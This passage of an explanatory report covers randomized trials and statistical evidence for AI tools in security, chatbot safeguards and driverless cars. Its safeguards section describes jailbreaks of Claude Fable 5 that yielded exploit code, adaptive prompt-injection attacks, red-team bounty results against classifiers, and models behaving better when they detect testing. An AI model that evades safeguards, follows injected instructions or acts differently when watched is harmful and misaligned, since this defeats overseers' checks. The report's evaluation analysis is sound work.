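A developer can change a model during a trial without announcing it. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone planning a cybersecurity experiment who noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, though its name had stayed the same. Researchers can ask the developer for a fixed version, but only the developer can guarantee that it won't change.

A fixed version can also become outdated during a trial. According to an organiser's account published by METR, four new leading models came out during Active Site's eight-week trial. The researchers gave the AI group access to new models from the three approved companies as they appeared. Their result therefore describes the effect of having the latest models in the summer of 2025, not of any one model.

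A short trial of a security tool gives the clearest result if the version stays fixed. Freezing the product during a year-long trial could leave firms without new protections, and few buyers would use it that way. It makes more sense in that case to test the product as the vendor updates it, record the date of every change, and limit the claim to that vendor's service over that period.

### Analysis by assigned group

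Some analysts will ignore the tool, and others will drop out. The main analysis should still count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, which statisticians call intention-to-treat analysis. Otherwise the groups being compared again depend partly on what the analysts chose to do.

Active Site's results show how much this can matter. One of its tasks was to keep human cells alive and growing.

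| Who counts | Success with AI | Success without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 153 participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| The 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Dropping the people with poor attendance makes the result statistically significant. But those who stayed in the AI group may differ from those who stayed in the control group, for example if AI kept some people from giving up. Hong and colleagues included all 153 participants in their main analysis and counted those who left early as failures.

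A firm deciding whether to buy a tool usually needs a comparison of everyone assigned the tool with everyone not assigned it, including those who ignored the tool, because some of its own analysts will ignore it too. Researchers can separately estimate the effect on people who used the tool because they were assigned it, using assignment as an instrumental variable.

### Microsoft's phishing triage trial

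Many firms ask employees to report suspicious emails, and analysts then have to find the real attacks among them. Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts these reports. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, the company describes a trial with 167 outside security analysts, randomly assigned to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) received emails in random order, without AI.
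- The "aware" group (56) received the emails that the agent considered malicious first, and saw its verdicts and explanations.
- The "blind" group (59) received emails in the same order as the aware group but did not know that AI had sorted them.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent classified all 93 correctly. With only 11 malicious emails, this result is weak evidence that the agent makes no mistakes. An agent that catches 80% of malicious emails, close to the rate Microsoft has measured in larger samples, would catch all 11 about 9% of the time.

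The researchers wanted to see how analysts cope with mistakes, so they created some by reversing the agent's verdict and attaching a plausible but false explanation. Each analyst sorted 25 emails:

- Four were malicious, and the agent's verdict was correct.
- Nineteen were harmless, and the agent's verdict was correct.
- One was malicious, but the agent called it harmless.
- One was harmless, but the agent called it malicious.

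Analysts who made an honest effort earned between $35 and $85, depending on their speed and accuracy.

In the headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes. The researchers also calculated the gain under less favourable assumptions.

| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's accuracy | Malicious emails found per minute, relative to control |
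|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

Here, 80% accuracy means that the agent catches 80% of malicious emails and that 80% of the emails it flags are malicious. The last row is Microsoft's pessimistic case. The second row is probably the best guide for a firm like Microsoft, because it combines the agent's usual accuracy with the share of malicious emails in the real sample.

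These figures assume that analysts never see the emails the product considers harmless, because it normally closes them. No analyst in the trial worked this way. The aware group went through all 25 emails, and the researchers then calculated what would have happened if the agent had closed the ones it considered harmless. When analysts read every email, the agent reduced the average time per email by only 11%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.47).

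Most of the gain therefore comes from reading fewer emails. In the first row of the table, 12% of the control group's emails are malicious, compared with all of the emails the agent flags, so threats are about 8.5 times as common among the flagged emails. In the last row, the share rises from 20% to 80%, a factor of four. The measured gains are roughly three quarters of these factors, partly because malicious emails take longer to check. The blind group's results also support the shorter queue as the main source of the gain. Microsoft attributes 83% of the 6.5-fold gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

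The agent also reduced false alarms. In the control group, 42% of the emails that analysts called malicious really were, compared with 88% with the agent at 80% accuracy.

Its effect on missed attacks is less clear. The control group caught 79% of malicious emails. With a perfect agent, the figure rises to 88%. At 80% accuracy, the agent closes a fifth of malicious emails before anyone sees them, and analysts recognise 88% of the rest, so the overall detection rate is

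$$0.8 \times 0.88 \approx 70\%$$

After adjusting for analysts' experience, the researchers estimated that detection was 4 percentage points lower than in the control group, not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.497). They concluded that productivity rose without reducing protection. But the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 16 points lower to 8 points higher. The trial was therefore too small to answer one of the study's questions, whether detection would stay within a narrow range, such as 3 points either way.

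The most worrying result is that analysts who saw the agent wrongly call malicious emails harmless missed 46% of those emails, compared with 17% in the control group (p = 0.001). Microsoft takes this as support for letting the agent automatically close emails it calls harmless, since analysts tend to agree with it anyway. But the analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent missed, and automatic closure would catch none. Out of every 100 malicious emails, an agent with 80% accuracy misses 20, and analysts who review everything would catch about 11 of those. If they reviewed the "harmless" emails without seeing the verdicts and did as well as the control group, they would catch about 17. Whether human review is worth the extra hours depends on how much damage a missed email can do.

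The researchers also excluded 13 responses that scored below 40% (three from the aware group, six from the blind group and four from the control group). Excluding responses based on performance departs from analysis by assigned group, although the researchers report that the exclusions didn't affect their overall findings.

The 33 guidelines include a template for stating a trial's findings. A fair version for this trial would be that, among outside analysts sorting 25 reported emails, access to the agent increased attacks found per minute by an estimated 3.1 to 6.5 times compared with a randomly ordered queue and no AI, assuming the agent closes the emails it considers harmless.

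Even if that claim is true, the agent may not prevent breaches. An employee had already reported each email, so at least one person already suspected it. A faster verdict could prevent harm if the SOC deletes copies of the email before other employees click on it, but the trial did not measure deletions or clicks. A firm might also use the time saved to investigate other attacks, or it might employ fewer analysts.

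### How many firms a trial of breaches needs

A trial that counts breaches has to be much larger. The usual formula for the number of firms in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the yearly risks of a breach without and with the tool. For a significance threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. If the tool lowers the risk from 5% to 4%, then

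$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.0475 + 0.0384)}{0.01^2} \approx 6{,}700$$

The trial needs about 13,400 firms in total. The table shows how the number changes with the assumptions.

| Yearly risk without and with the tool | Firms per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 2.5% | 900 |
| 5% and 4% | 6,700 |
| 5% and 4.5% | 28,400 |
| 2% and 1.6% | 17,300 |
| 20% and 16% | 1,400 |

The last two rows assume the same relative benefit as a fall from 5% to 4%. A trial in high-risk firms can therefore be much smaller, though its result may not apply to other firms. Following the firms for three years would also reduce the number needed in each group, from 6,700 to about 2,400. But the control group would have to wait three years for the tool, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

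*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about AI, because early false positives can mislead a young field. At that threshold, a trial would need about 11,400 firms per group to detect a fall in the share of firms breached from 5% to 4%. The stricter threshold is easy to use when the outcome is an analyst's speed, but it could make an already difficult trial of breaches impossible.

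The number also rises if the trial assigns firms in clusters. Suppose a managed service provider, a company that runs IT or security for other firms, installs the tool for all its clients or none. Clients of the same provider share its strengths and mistakes, so each additional client provides less new information. The required number of firms is multiplied by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of firms per provider and $\rho$ measures how similar their risks are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical outcomes. With 50 clients per provider and a $\rho$ of only 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98. Each group would then need about 13,300 firms, or roughly 270 providers.

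By contrast, a trial of analysts' speed needs only about 100 people per group to detect a moderate difference of 0.4 standard deviations. This is largely why researchers usually measure surrogate outcomes. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants.

All these calculations depend on a guess about the risk without the tool, and the guess can be badly wrong. Active Site expected 18.8% of its control group and 40.4% of its AI group to complete the three main laboratory tasks, but 5 of 76 people in the control group (6.6%) and 4 of 77 in the AI group (5.2%) did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Anyone planning a trial that counts breaches should first measure how often similar firms report them.

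### Who could run it

Insurers are well placed to run such a trial because they have thousands of policyholders and already record claims. An insurer could offer an AI tool free to a random half of its smaller clients and count claims over the next year. It would also have to check both groups for incidents that never led to a claim.

Managed service providers can install a tool for many clients at once and record exactly when they switch it on. Randomizing individual clients would require fewer firms than randomizing whole providers, but the same staff would then serve both groups and could apply what they learn from the tool to clients without it.

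Governments can pay for tools and require firms to report incidents. If a government can fund an AI tool for only half the hospitals that apply, it could choose among them by lottery, which is also a fair way to share a limited budget.

A staged rollout makes randomization easier to accept because everybody eventually gets the tool. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often introduce products in phases anyway. If the order is random, as it could have been for Security Copilot, the firms still waiting serve as the control group. Researchers should compare the two groups over the same months, since attacks change over time. The comparison ends when the last firms receive the tool, so a rollout that takes only a few weeks will provide little evidence about breaches.

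Another option is to randomly encourage some firms to use the tool, as with the voucher lottery in the earlier example of an instrumental variable. No firm has to go without the tool, but the trial must be much larger. If vouchers again raise use from 20% to 60%, and the tool lowers a user's risk from 5% to 4%, the risk in the two groups differs by 0.4 percentage points. Detecting that difference would take about 43,000 firms per group, so this design is more realistic for a national programme than for a single insurer.

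Money may be less of an obstacle than staff. In an account published by METR, the organiser of Active Site's trial reports that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The hardest part was finding people who could run such a complicated operation. Most of the costs were fixed, so testing an additional model would have been fairly cheap. The organiser therefore proposes testing several models together in a trial perhaps every six months, with quicker tests in between. An insurer or government agency could likewise keep a permanent trial team and use the same network of firms to test one tool after another.

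### The UC San Diego Health trial

Large field trials in security are possible, as a test of phishing training at UC San Diego Health shows. Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations do this monthly, and selling these exercises is a multi-billion-dollar industry. The training tested at UC San Diego did not use AI, but an employer could test an AI tool in much the same way.

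*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) describes how the hospital system randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups. Every employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Four groups saw different kinds of training page after clicking, while the control group saw only an error message. The researchers calculated that they needed 2,693 people per group to detect a difference of 5 percentage points with 90% power, and they had about 3,950.

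Employees in the training groups clicked on phishing links at an average rate of about 12%, compared with 14% in the control group, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The odds ratio was 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), so the benefit was probably real but very small.

Without a control group, the hospital could easily have reached a different conclusion. The click rate ranged from 1.8% for a fake password warning to 30.8% for a supposed change to the vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email first and the password warning later would have seen the click rate fall by 94%, even if the training did nothing.

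Employees paid little attention to the training. More than half of the sessions lasted less than 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. In earlier laboratory studies, volunteers often spent several minutes on the material, which may explain why those studies found larger benefits.

People who completed an interactive training session were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email than people who started one and didn't finish. Because employees chose whether to finish, this difference may reflect a bias like healthy-adopter bias, though a vendor could present it as the benefit of completing the training. Ho and colleagues argue that this bias can't be the whole explanation, because people who completed the non-interactive training did no better than those who didn't. Only a trial that randomly required some employees to finish could settle whether finishing caused the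 difference.

The hospital also required a separate annual security course. Employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before. The timing of the course was not randomized, so this is weaker evidence than the result for the training pages. UC San Diego's press release, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, covers both types of training under one headline.

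The trial was feasible largely because the hospital already sent fake phishing emails and recorded who clicked. But in each of two months, Microsoft's email filter quarantined nearly all the messages to one part of the control group, so the researchers had to exclude those people's data for that month.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) had already reported a similar result at another organisation. The study followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that similar training did not make them more resistant to phishing, and could even make them more likely to fall for it.

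## Testing safeguards built into AI models

A trial that counts breaches needs thousands of firms. Testing a safeguard is easier in one respect, because its developers can send the model the same request with and without the safeguard. But the harm may be too rare to appear in a test, and attackers change their methods once they learn what a safeguard blocks.

### Choosing the comparator

*SAFE-Teen* (2026) uses the basic design, which is to test the same models with and without a safeguard. Researchers at Vals AI, which evaluates AI models, and Stanford University simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, with and without a standing instruction written with teenagers in mind. The failure rate on the study's safety criteria was 43.3% without the instruction and 24.9% with it, a relative risk of 0.58. Healthy-adopter bias can't explain the gap, because the same models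 ran in both conditions. However, the study measured only what chatbots wrote to simulated teenagers, so it doesn't show whether the instruction reduces harm to real ones.

Outsiders rarely have access to a model without its safeguards. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) tested both the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI and the versions that companies offer to software developers, which usually have fewer protections. Across both versions, 145 of 420 attacks (35%) produced harmful content in full. The developer version is only a rough substitute for a model without safeguards because it can have filters of its own, so comparing the two versions could miss part of what the safeguards do.

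Some questions require comparing a model with other available models, rather than with the same model without its safeguards. In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for all users. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. The safeguards failed to block the requests, but the failure gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, though anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could check it.

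Anyone reporting a test result needs to give the version of the safeguards as well as the version of the model. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that any score for Fable 5 with its safeguards on describes "a moving target", since Anthropic can retune them at any time. It has done so at least twice. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and accepted more false alarms on ordinary programming tasks. In August it loosened the safeguards for biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this change cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement doesn't give the share it misses, so readers can't tell how much protection the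 company gave up, if any.

### The rule of three

Developers often report that a model produced no harmful answers in a test. Surgeons used to make similar claims about new keyhole operations, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication nobody has seen yet may still happen. If the true rate of harm is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no harm in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

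$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The result is the rule of three, which Eypasch and colleagues credit to Hanley and recommend for more than 30 trials.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses all of them could still have a failure rate of up to 3/520, or about 0.6%. If users sent it 100,000 similar requests, it might answer almost 600 of them.

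The rule gives a pessimistic limit rather than a best estimate, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing the two when comparing options. Suppose one safeguard has no failures in 100 trials and another has two in 1,000. Comparing the first safeguard's limit of 3% with the second's observed rate of 0.2% would make the first look 15 times worse, although it has never failed and its limit is high because it had only 100 trials.

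### How far a clean result should change a belief

The rule of three doesn't show how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the model produces harm at rate $p_1$. Under the other, it is safer and produces harm at a lower rate $p_0$, which Kaur usually sets at half of $p_1$. After $n$ clean prompts, the odds that the riskier hypothesis is true are multiplied by the likelihood ratio

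$$\left[\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right]^n$$

If the two hypotheses are harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 prompts without harm give a likelihood ratio of 0.1. Someone who initially thought the hypotheses equally likely should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 9%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 prompts without harm give a ratio of only 0.77, which lowers the probability from 50% to 44%. This result hardly distinguishes the hypotheses because 520 prompts would probably produce no harm at either rate.

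The table gives the number of clean prompts that Kaur calculates for different shifts towards the safer hypothesis.

| Harm rate under the riskier hypothesis | Odds shift twofold | Odds shift tenfold | Odds shift a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur calls the most that a single result can shift the odds on a given testing budget the "evidential ceiling". If a laboratory can run 100,000 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds less than twofold once the riskier rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur doesn't claim to know which harms are that rare. For any that are, Kaur recommends that laboratories look for other kinds of evidence instead of building ever larger sets of prompts.

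A safeguard that halves a harm rate of 0.1% is harder to detect than one that eliminates the harm. If the safer hypothesis is that harm never happens, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of $0.999^{520}$, or 0.59, instead of 0.77. That is still weak evidence, but a developer claiming a very large reduction needs fewer prompts than the table suggests.

A single failure can be weaker evidence of risk than it seems. If one hypothesis puts the failure rate at 1% and another puts it at 0.5%, they predict about five and three failures in 520 prompts, so exactly one failure favours the safer hypothesis. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the riskier hypothesis, but only by a factor of 1.54. However, one failure that testers can reproduce is nearly conclusive when the question is whether the model can produce a certain dangerous answer at all. Refusals cannot settle that question, however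 many testers observe.

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that may benefit if customers want more demanding tests. But the mathematics is elementary, as the paper says, and anyone can check it with a calculator.

### Why the prompts must be independent

These formulas assume that every prompt is an independent trial. Test writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The same correction applies as for firms that share a managed service provider. If 520 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they carry about as much information as 274 independent prompts, and the rule-of-three limit rises from 0.6% to about 1.1%. The 32,555 conversations in *SAFE-Teen* likewise came from only 106 basic scenarios.

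Reports can also mix counts of prompts with counts of responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which found harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. If Anthropic counted a prompt whenever at least one of its responses was harmful, the rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%. The rate per response is the one that matters to users, because they receive responses.

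The test prompts must also resemble those the model will receive in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. A test of misuse should resemble attackers' requests rather than those of ordinary users, which makes this gap less of a problem. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody outside the companies can measure how closely the test prompts resemble them.

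### What an attack success rate can show

Researchers test safeguards by attacking them (red-teaming) and often report the share of attacks that work, called the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of these rates are often invalid because the rates measure different things. They liken this to a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

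For example, some researchers attack once per request, while others attack many times and count a success if any attempt works. If an attack has a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

Two teams could therefore report 2% and 64% for the same attack on the same model. Rates also depend on which requests the researchers use and how they decide that an answer is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, recommend defining the attack, the goals and what counts as success before comparing rates.

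Even a well-measured rate can be weak evidence about safety. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often an attack works on unsafe models than on acceptably safe ones. The last two columns of the table show how much one result multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe.

| Success against unsafe models | Success against safe models | If the attack works | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
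| 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

The attack in the last row nearly always works, but its success doesn't help testers tell which kind of model they have. The attack in the first row is far more useful. According to Kaur, one failed campaign with it provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed test of a harm with a 0.1% rate.

To learn these success rates, testers need a positive control, a model they know can produce the harm. The obvious choice is the same model without safeguards. If a team can't get dangerous information out of that version either, its failure against the protected version isn't evidence that the safeguards work. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. The rate for safe models is even harder to estimate. A model that can tell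 it is being tested may also behave better than it would in use, which makes a test that finds no harm weaker evidence of safety than the formula suggests.

After the Amazon episode, Anthropic proposed rating each bypass by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. These ratings depend partly on judgement, but they are more relevant to harm than a count of forbidden answers.

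### Attackers who adapt

Tests of a safeguard measure its efficacy against the attacks they include. That efficacy may fall as soon as people have a reason to defeat the safeguard, because attackers can study it, try variations and share whatever works. A drug's target does not usually adapt in this way. Bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic, but they don't study the trial results to find out where it failed.

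In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. Defences that stop fixed attacks of this kind can be much weaker against attacks that adapt to the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested existing defences against both, and some of those that did best against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. The main comparison used a small model, and the paper presents a rival defence, so its researchers had a reason to look hard for weaknesses in the others. But *AutoDojo* (2026), which introduces a test rather than a defence, also found that most defences that stopped fixed attacks gave much weaker protection against adaptive ones.

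An unsuccessful adaptive attack doesn't prove that a defence is strong, since the attacker may have been bad at adapting. *RAISED* (2026) reports an adaptive attack on its own defence that never received enough feedback to improve. The paper rightly doesn't count this as a success for the defence and limits its claim to fixed attacks.

Anthropic's new cyber classifier for Fable 5 blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic trained the classifier to stop that technique, so the figure shows that the fix worked. It does not measure how long a skilled attacker would need to find another technique.

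Anthropic has published more about its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Exstill* (2026) reports that in the first evaluation, the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which people attacked four generations of the system for rewards, trying to get answers to eight dangerous questions. The researchers recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when one method got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

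| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 695,000 | 13 |
| Classifier that reads requests and answers together | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 |

The final version looks nearly four times as strong as the earlier one, per attempt. But at the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. Even this calculation favors the final version, because it treats the attempts as independent, when a hundred attempts by an expert who learns from each one are really a single campaign. The systems also protected different models, and the rewards and questions changed.

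No method in the programme got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. However, Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find methods that worked universally, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the programme's result holds only for its own participants.

A determined expert may always be able to defeat a model's safeguards, so the effort required can be a more useful measure than whether anyone succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. For requests related to biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the safeguards of one and more than seven hours for the other. This is encouraging, but it covers only two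 systems, and the 10-minute attack relied on a weakness that was already public. AISI also found much less progress outside biology. It warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, since the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

### Evidence from live use

Little is public about what safeguards do once people are using a model. No developer appears to have published results from a randomized rollout of a safeguard with real harm as the outcome, or counts of misuse with and without a safeguard. The available evidence mostly covers false alarms and response quality.

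Anthropic ran the final version of its classifiers on live traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where the classifiers recorded what they would have blocked without blocking it. They flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% in the first evaluation, a fall of 87%. But their comparison of the four systems gives a rate of 0.073% for the earlier system, which makes the fall about 32%. It also gives rates below 0.04% for the two systems in between. The final version needs much less compute than any of the others, so it may still be the best choice.

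A shadow deployment shows how often a safeguard would interrupt people, but not how much harm it would prevent, because nobody knows how many of the flagged requests were dangerous or how many dangerous requests it missed. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes another system for screening requests, also distinguishes block rates from error rates and notes that estimating errors requires a sample of independently judged requests.

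*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a much smaller deployment with a plan registered in advance. The safeguard monitors an AI agent for output that looks plausible but is wrong. A trial run exposed a recurring false alarm, which the developers fixed, and the monitor then ran in shadow mode for 26 days without raising an alarm. Because the run was so short, the true share of days with an alarm could still be as high as 11%. The absence of alarms is also hard to interpret, because a monitor that detects nothing would have raised none either.

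OpenAI has published figures from a far larger deployment. In October 2025 it updated ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports, on three measures, how much less often the new model's responses fell short of the company's guidelines.

| Type of conversation | Live traffic | Clinicians' ratings of difficult cases | Automated tests of difficult cases |
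|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 89% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 61% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 94% fewer |

All nine figures are in the same direction but vary widely in size, partly because they use different baselines. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the previous version of GPT-5. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

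OpenAI compared live traffic before and after the update and did not describe randomizing users, so changes in who used ChatGPT or what they discussed could have affected the figures. OpenAI estimates that only 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it warns that small differences in how it detects such rare conversations can change the results considerably. It measured whether ChatGPT followed the company's guidelines but did not report what happened to the users.

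The closest thing to a randomized trial in ordinary use is AISI's *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025). The researchers recruited 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly gave the model either a safety-oriented instruction or a minimal one. A separate filter replaced potentially harmful advice before participants saw it, so the researchers could count harmful responses without exposing anyone to them.

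Only 0.09% of the model's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and those messages would have reached 22 people. The rate didn't differ detectably between the two instructions, but 22 cases are too few to support Luettgau and colleagues' conclusion that such instructions have limited impact on safety. If the safety instruction had halved the number of people affected, the split might have been about 13 to 7, and chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. *SAFE-Teen* found a large effect from a similar kind of safeguard partly because its scenarios made failures common. The two results are compatible, and neither shows how much harm such an instruction would prevent among the people most at risk.

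A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a far more informative trial. Luettgau and colleagues cite an estimate of 800 million ChatGPT users. If that many people use it in a week, 0.15% of them is 1.2 million, and a randomly chosen 1% of all users would include about 12,000 people with signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company could release an update to that 1% a week before everyone else and measure precisely how it changes the model's responses. If even a short delay seems unethical, the company could have the old and new versions answer the same messages, show users only the answer from the better-protected version, and ask clinicians to rate both answers without knowing which version produced each.

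Misuse is harder to study this way. An attacker in the group without a safeguard could cause serious harm, and one in the protected group could open another account or switch to another company's model. Counts of the misuse a company detects are biased in the same way as counts of breaches, because a better monitor catches more attackers.

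## Driving and breast screening, where harm has been counted

In two fields, researchers have measured AI's effect on harm itself, or on something very close to it. Driverless taxis have covered enough miles for researchers to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers in observational studies. In Sweden, a randomized trial of AI in breast screening enrolled more than 100,000 women and followed them to find cancers the screening had missed.

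### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo with human drivers. It covers 56.7 million miles without a driver and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury-causing crashes were 96% less common (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

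On its website, Waymo applies the same methods to newer data covering nearly five times as many miles, and the reduction at intersections is still 96%. The table shows the crash counts that Waymo's published figures imply through June 2026. The intervals account only for random variation in the number of Waymo's crashes.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
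|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 0.18 (0.15 to 0.21) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 0.18 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.15) |

The benefit varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 72, but 88 rear-end crashes where humans would have had 169. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

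### How to match the miles

Crash rates depend heavily on where people drive. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing Waymo's cars in San Francisco with human drivers in Phoenix would show a 66% reduction in injury crashes, instead of the 90% reduction relative to human drivers in San Francisco.

A fair benchmark weights human crash rates by where the automated cars drive:

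$$B = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the human crash rate in area $k$ and $w_k$ is the share of the automated cars' miles in that area. Waymo applies this weighting to small areas within each city, because dense districts have more crashes. It also restricts the human data to passenger vehicles and excludes freeways from both the human and the automated data.

Reporting rules differ too. Until June 2025, American operators had to report almost any contact between an automated vehicle and something else, while human drivers generally have to report only injuries or damage above about $1,000. Federal researchers estimate that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The airbag figures also show an 82% reduction, without any such correction.

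Comparing crashes by whether a car was towed would make automated cars look worse than they are, because operators recover a car that can't resume driving itself even if the damage is slight. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, an independent analysis of federal crash reports, Jang (2026) counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other party did.

Researchers also have to use the same unit for both crash rates. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Operators count each of their own vehicles in a crash, so comparing their rate with the human figure of 1.9 would make an equally safe fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

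Waymo's main comparison doesn't adjust for the age of the vehicles, although newer cars tend to have better safety features. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo addressed this in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so vehicle age seems to explain very little of the difference.

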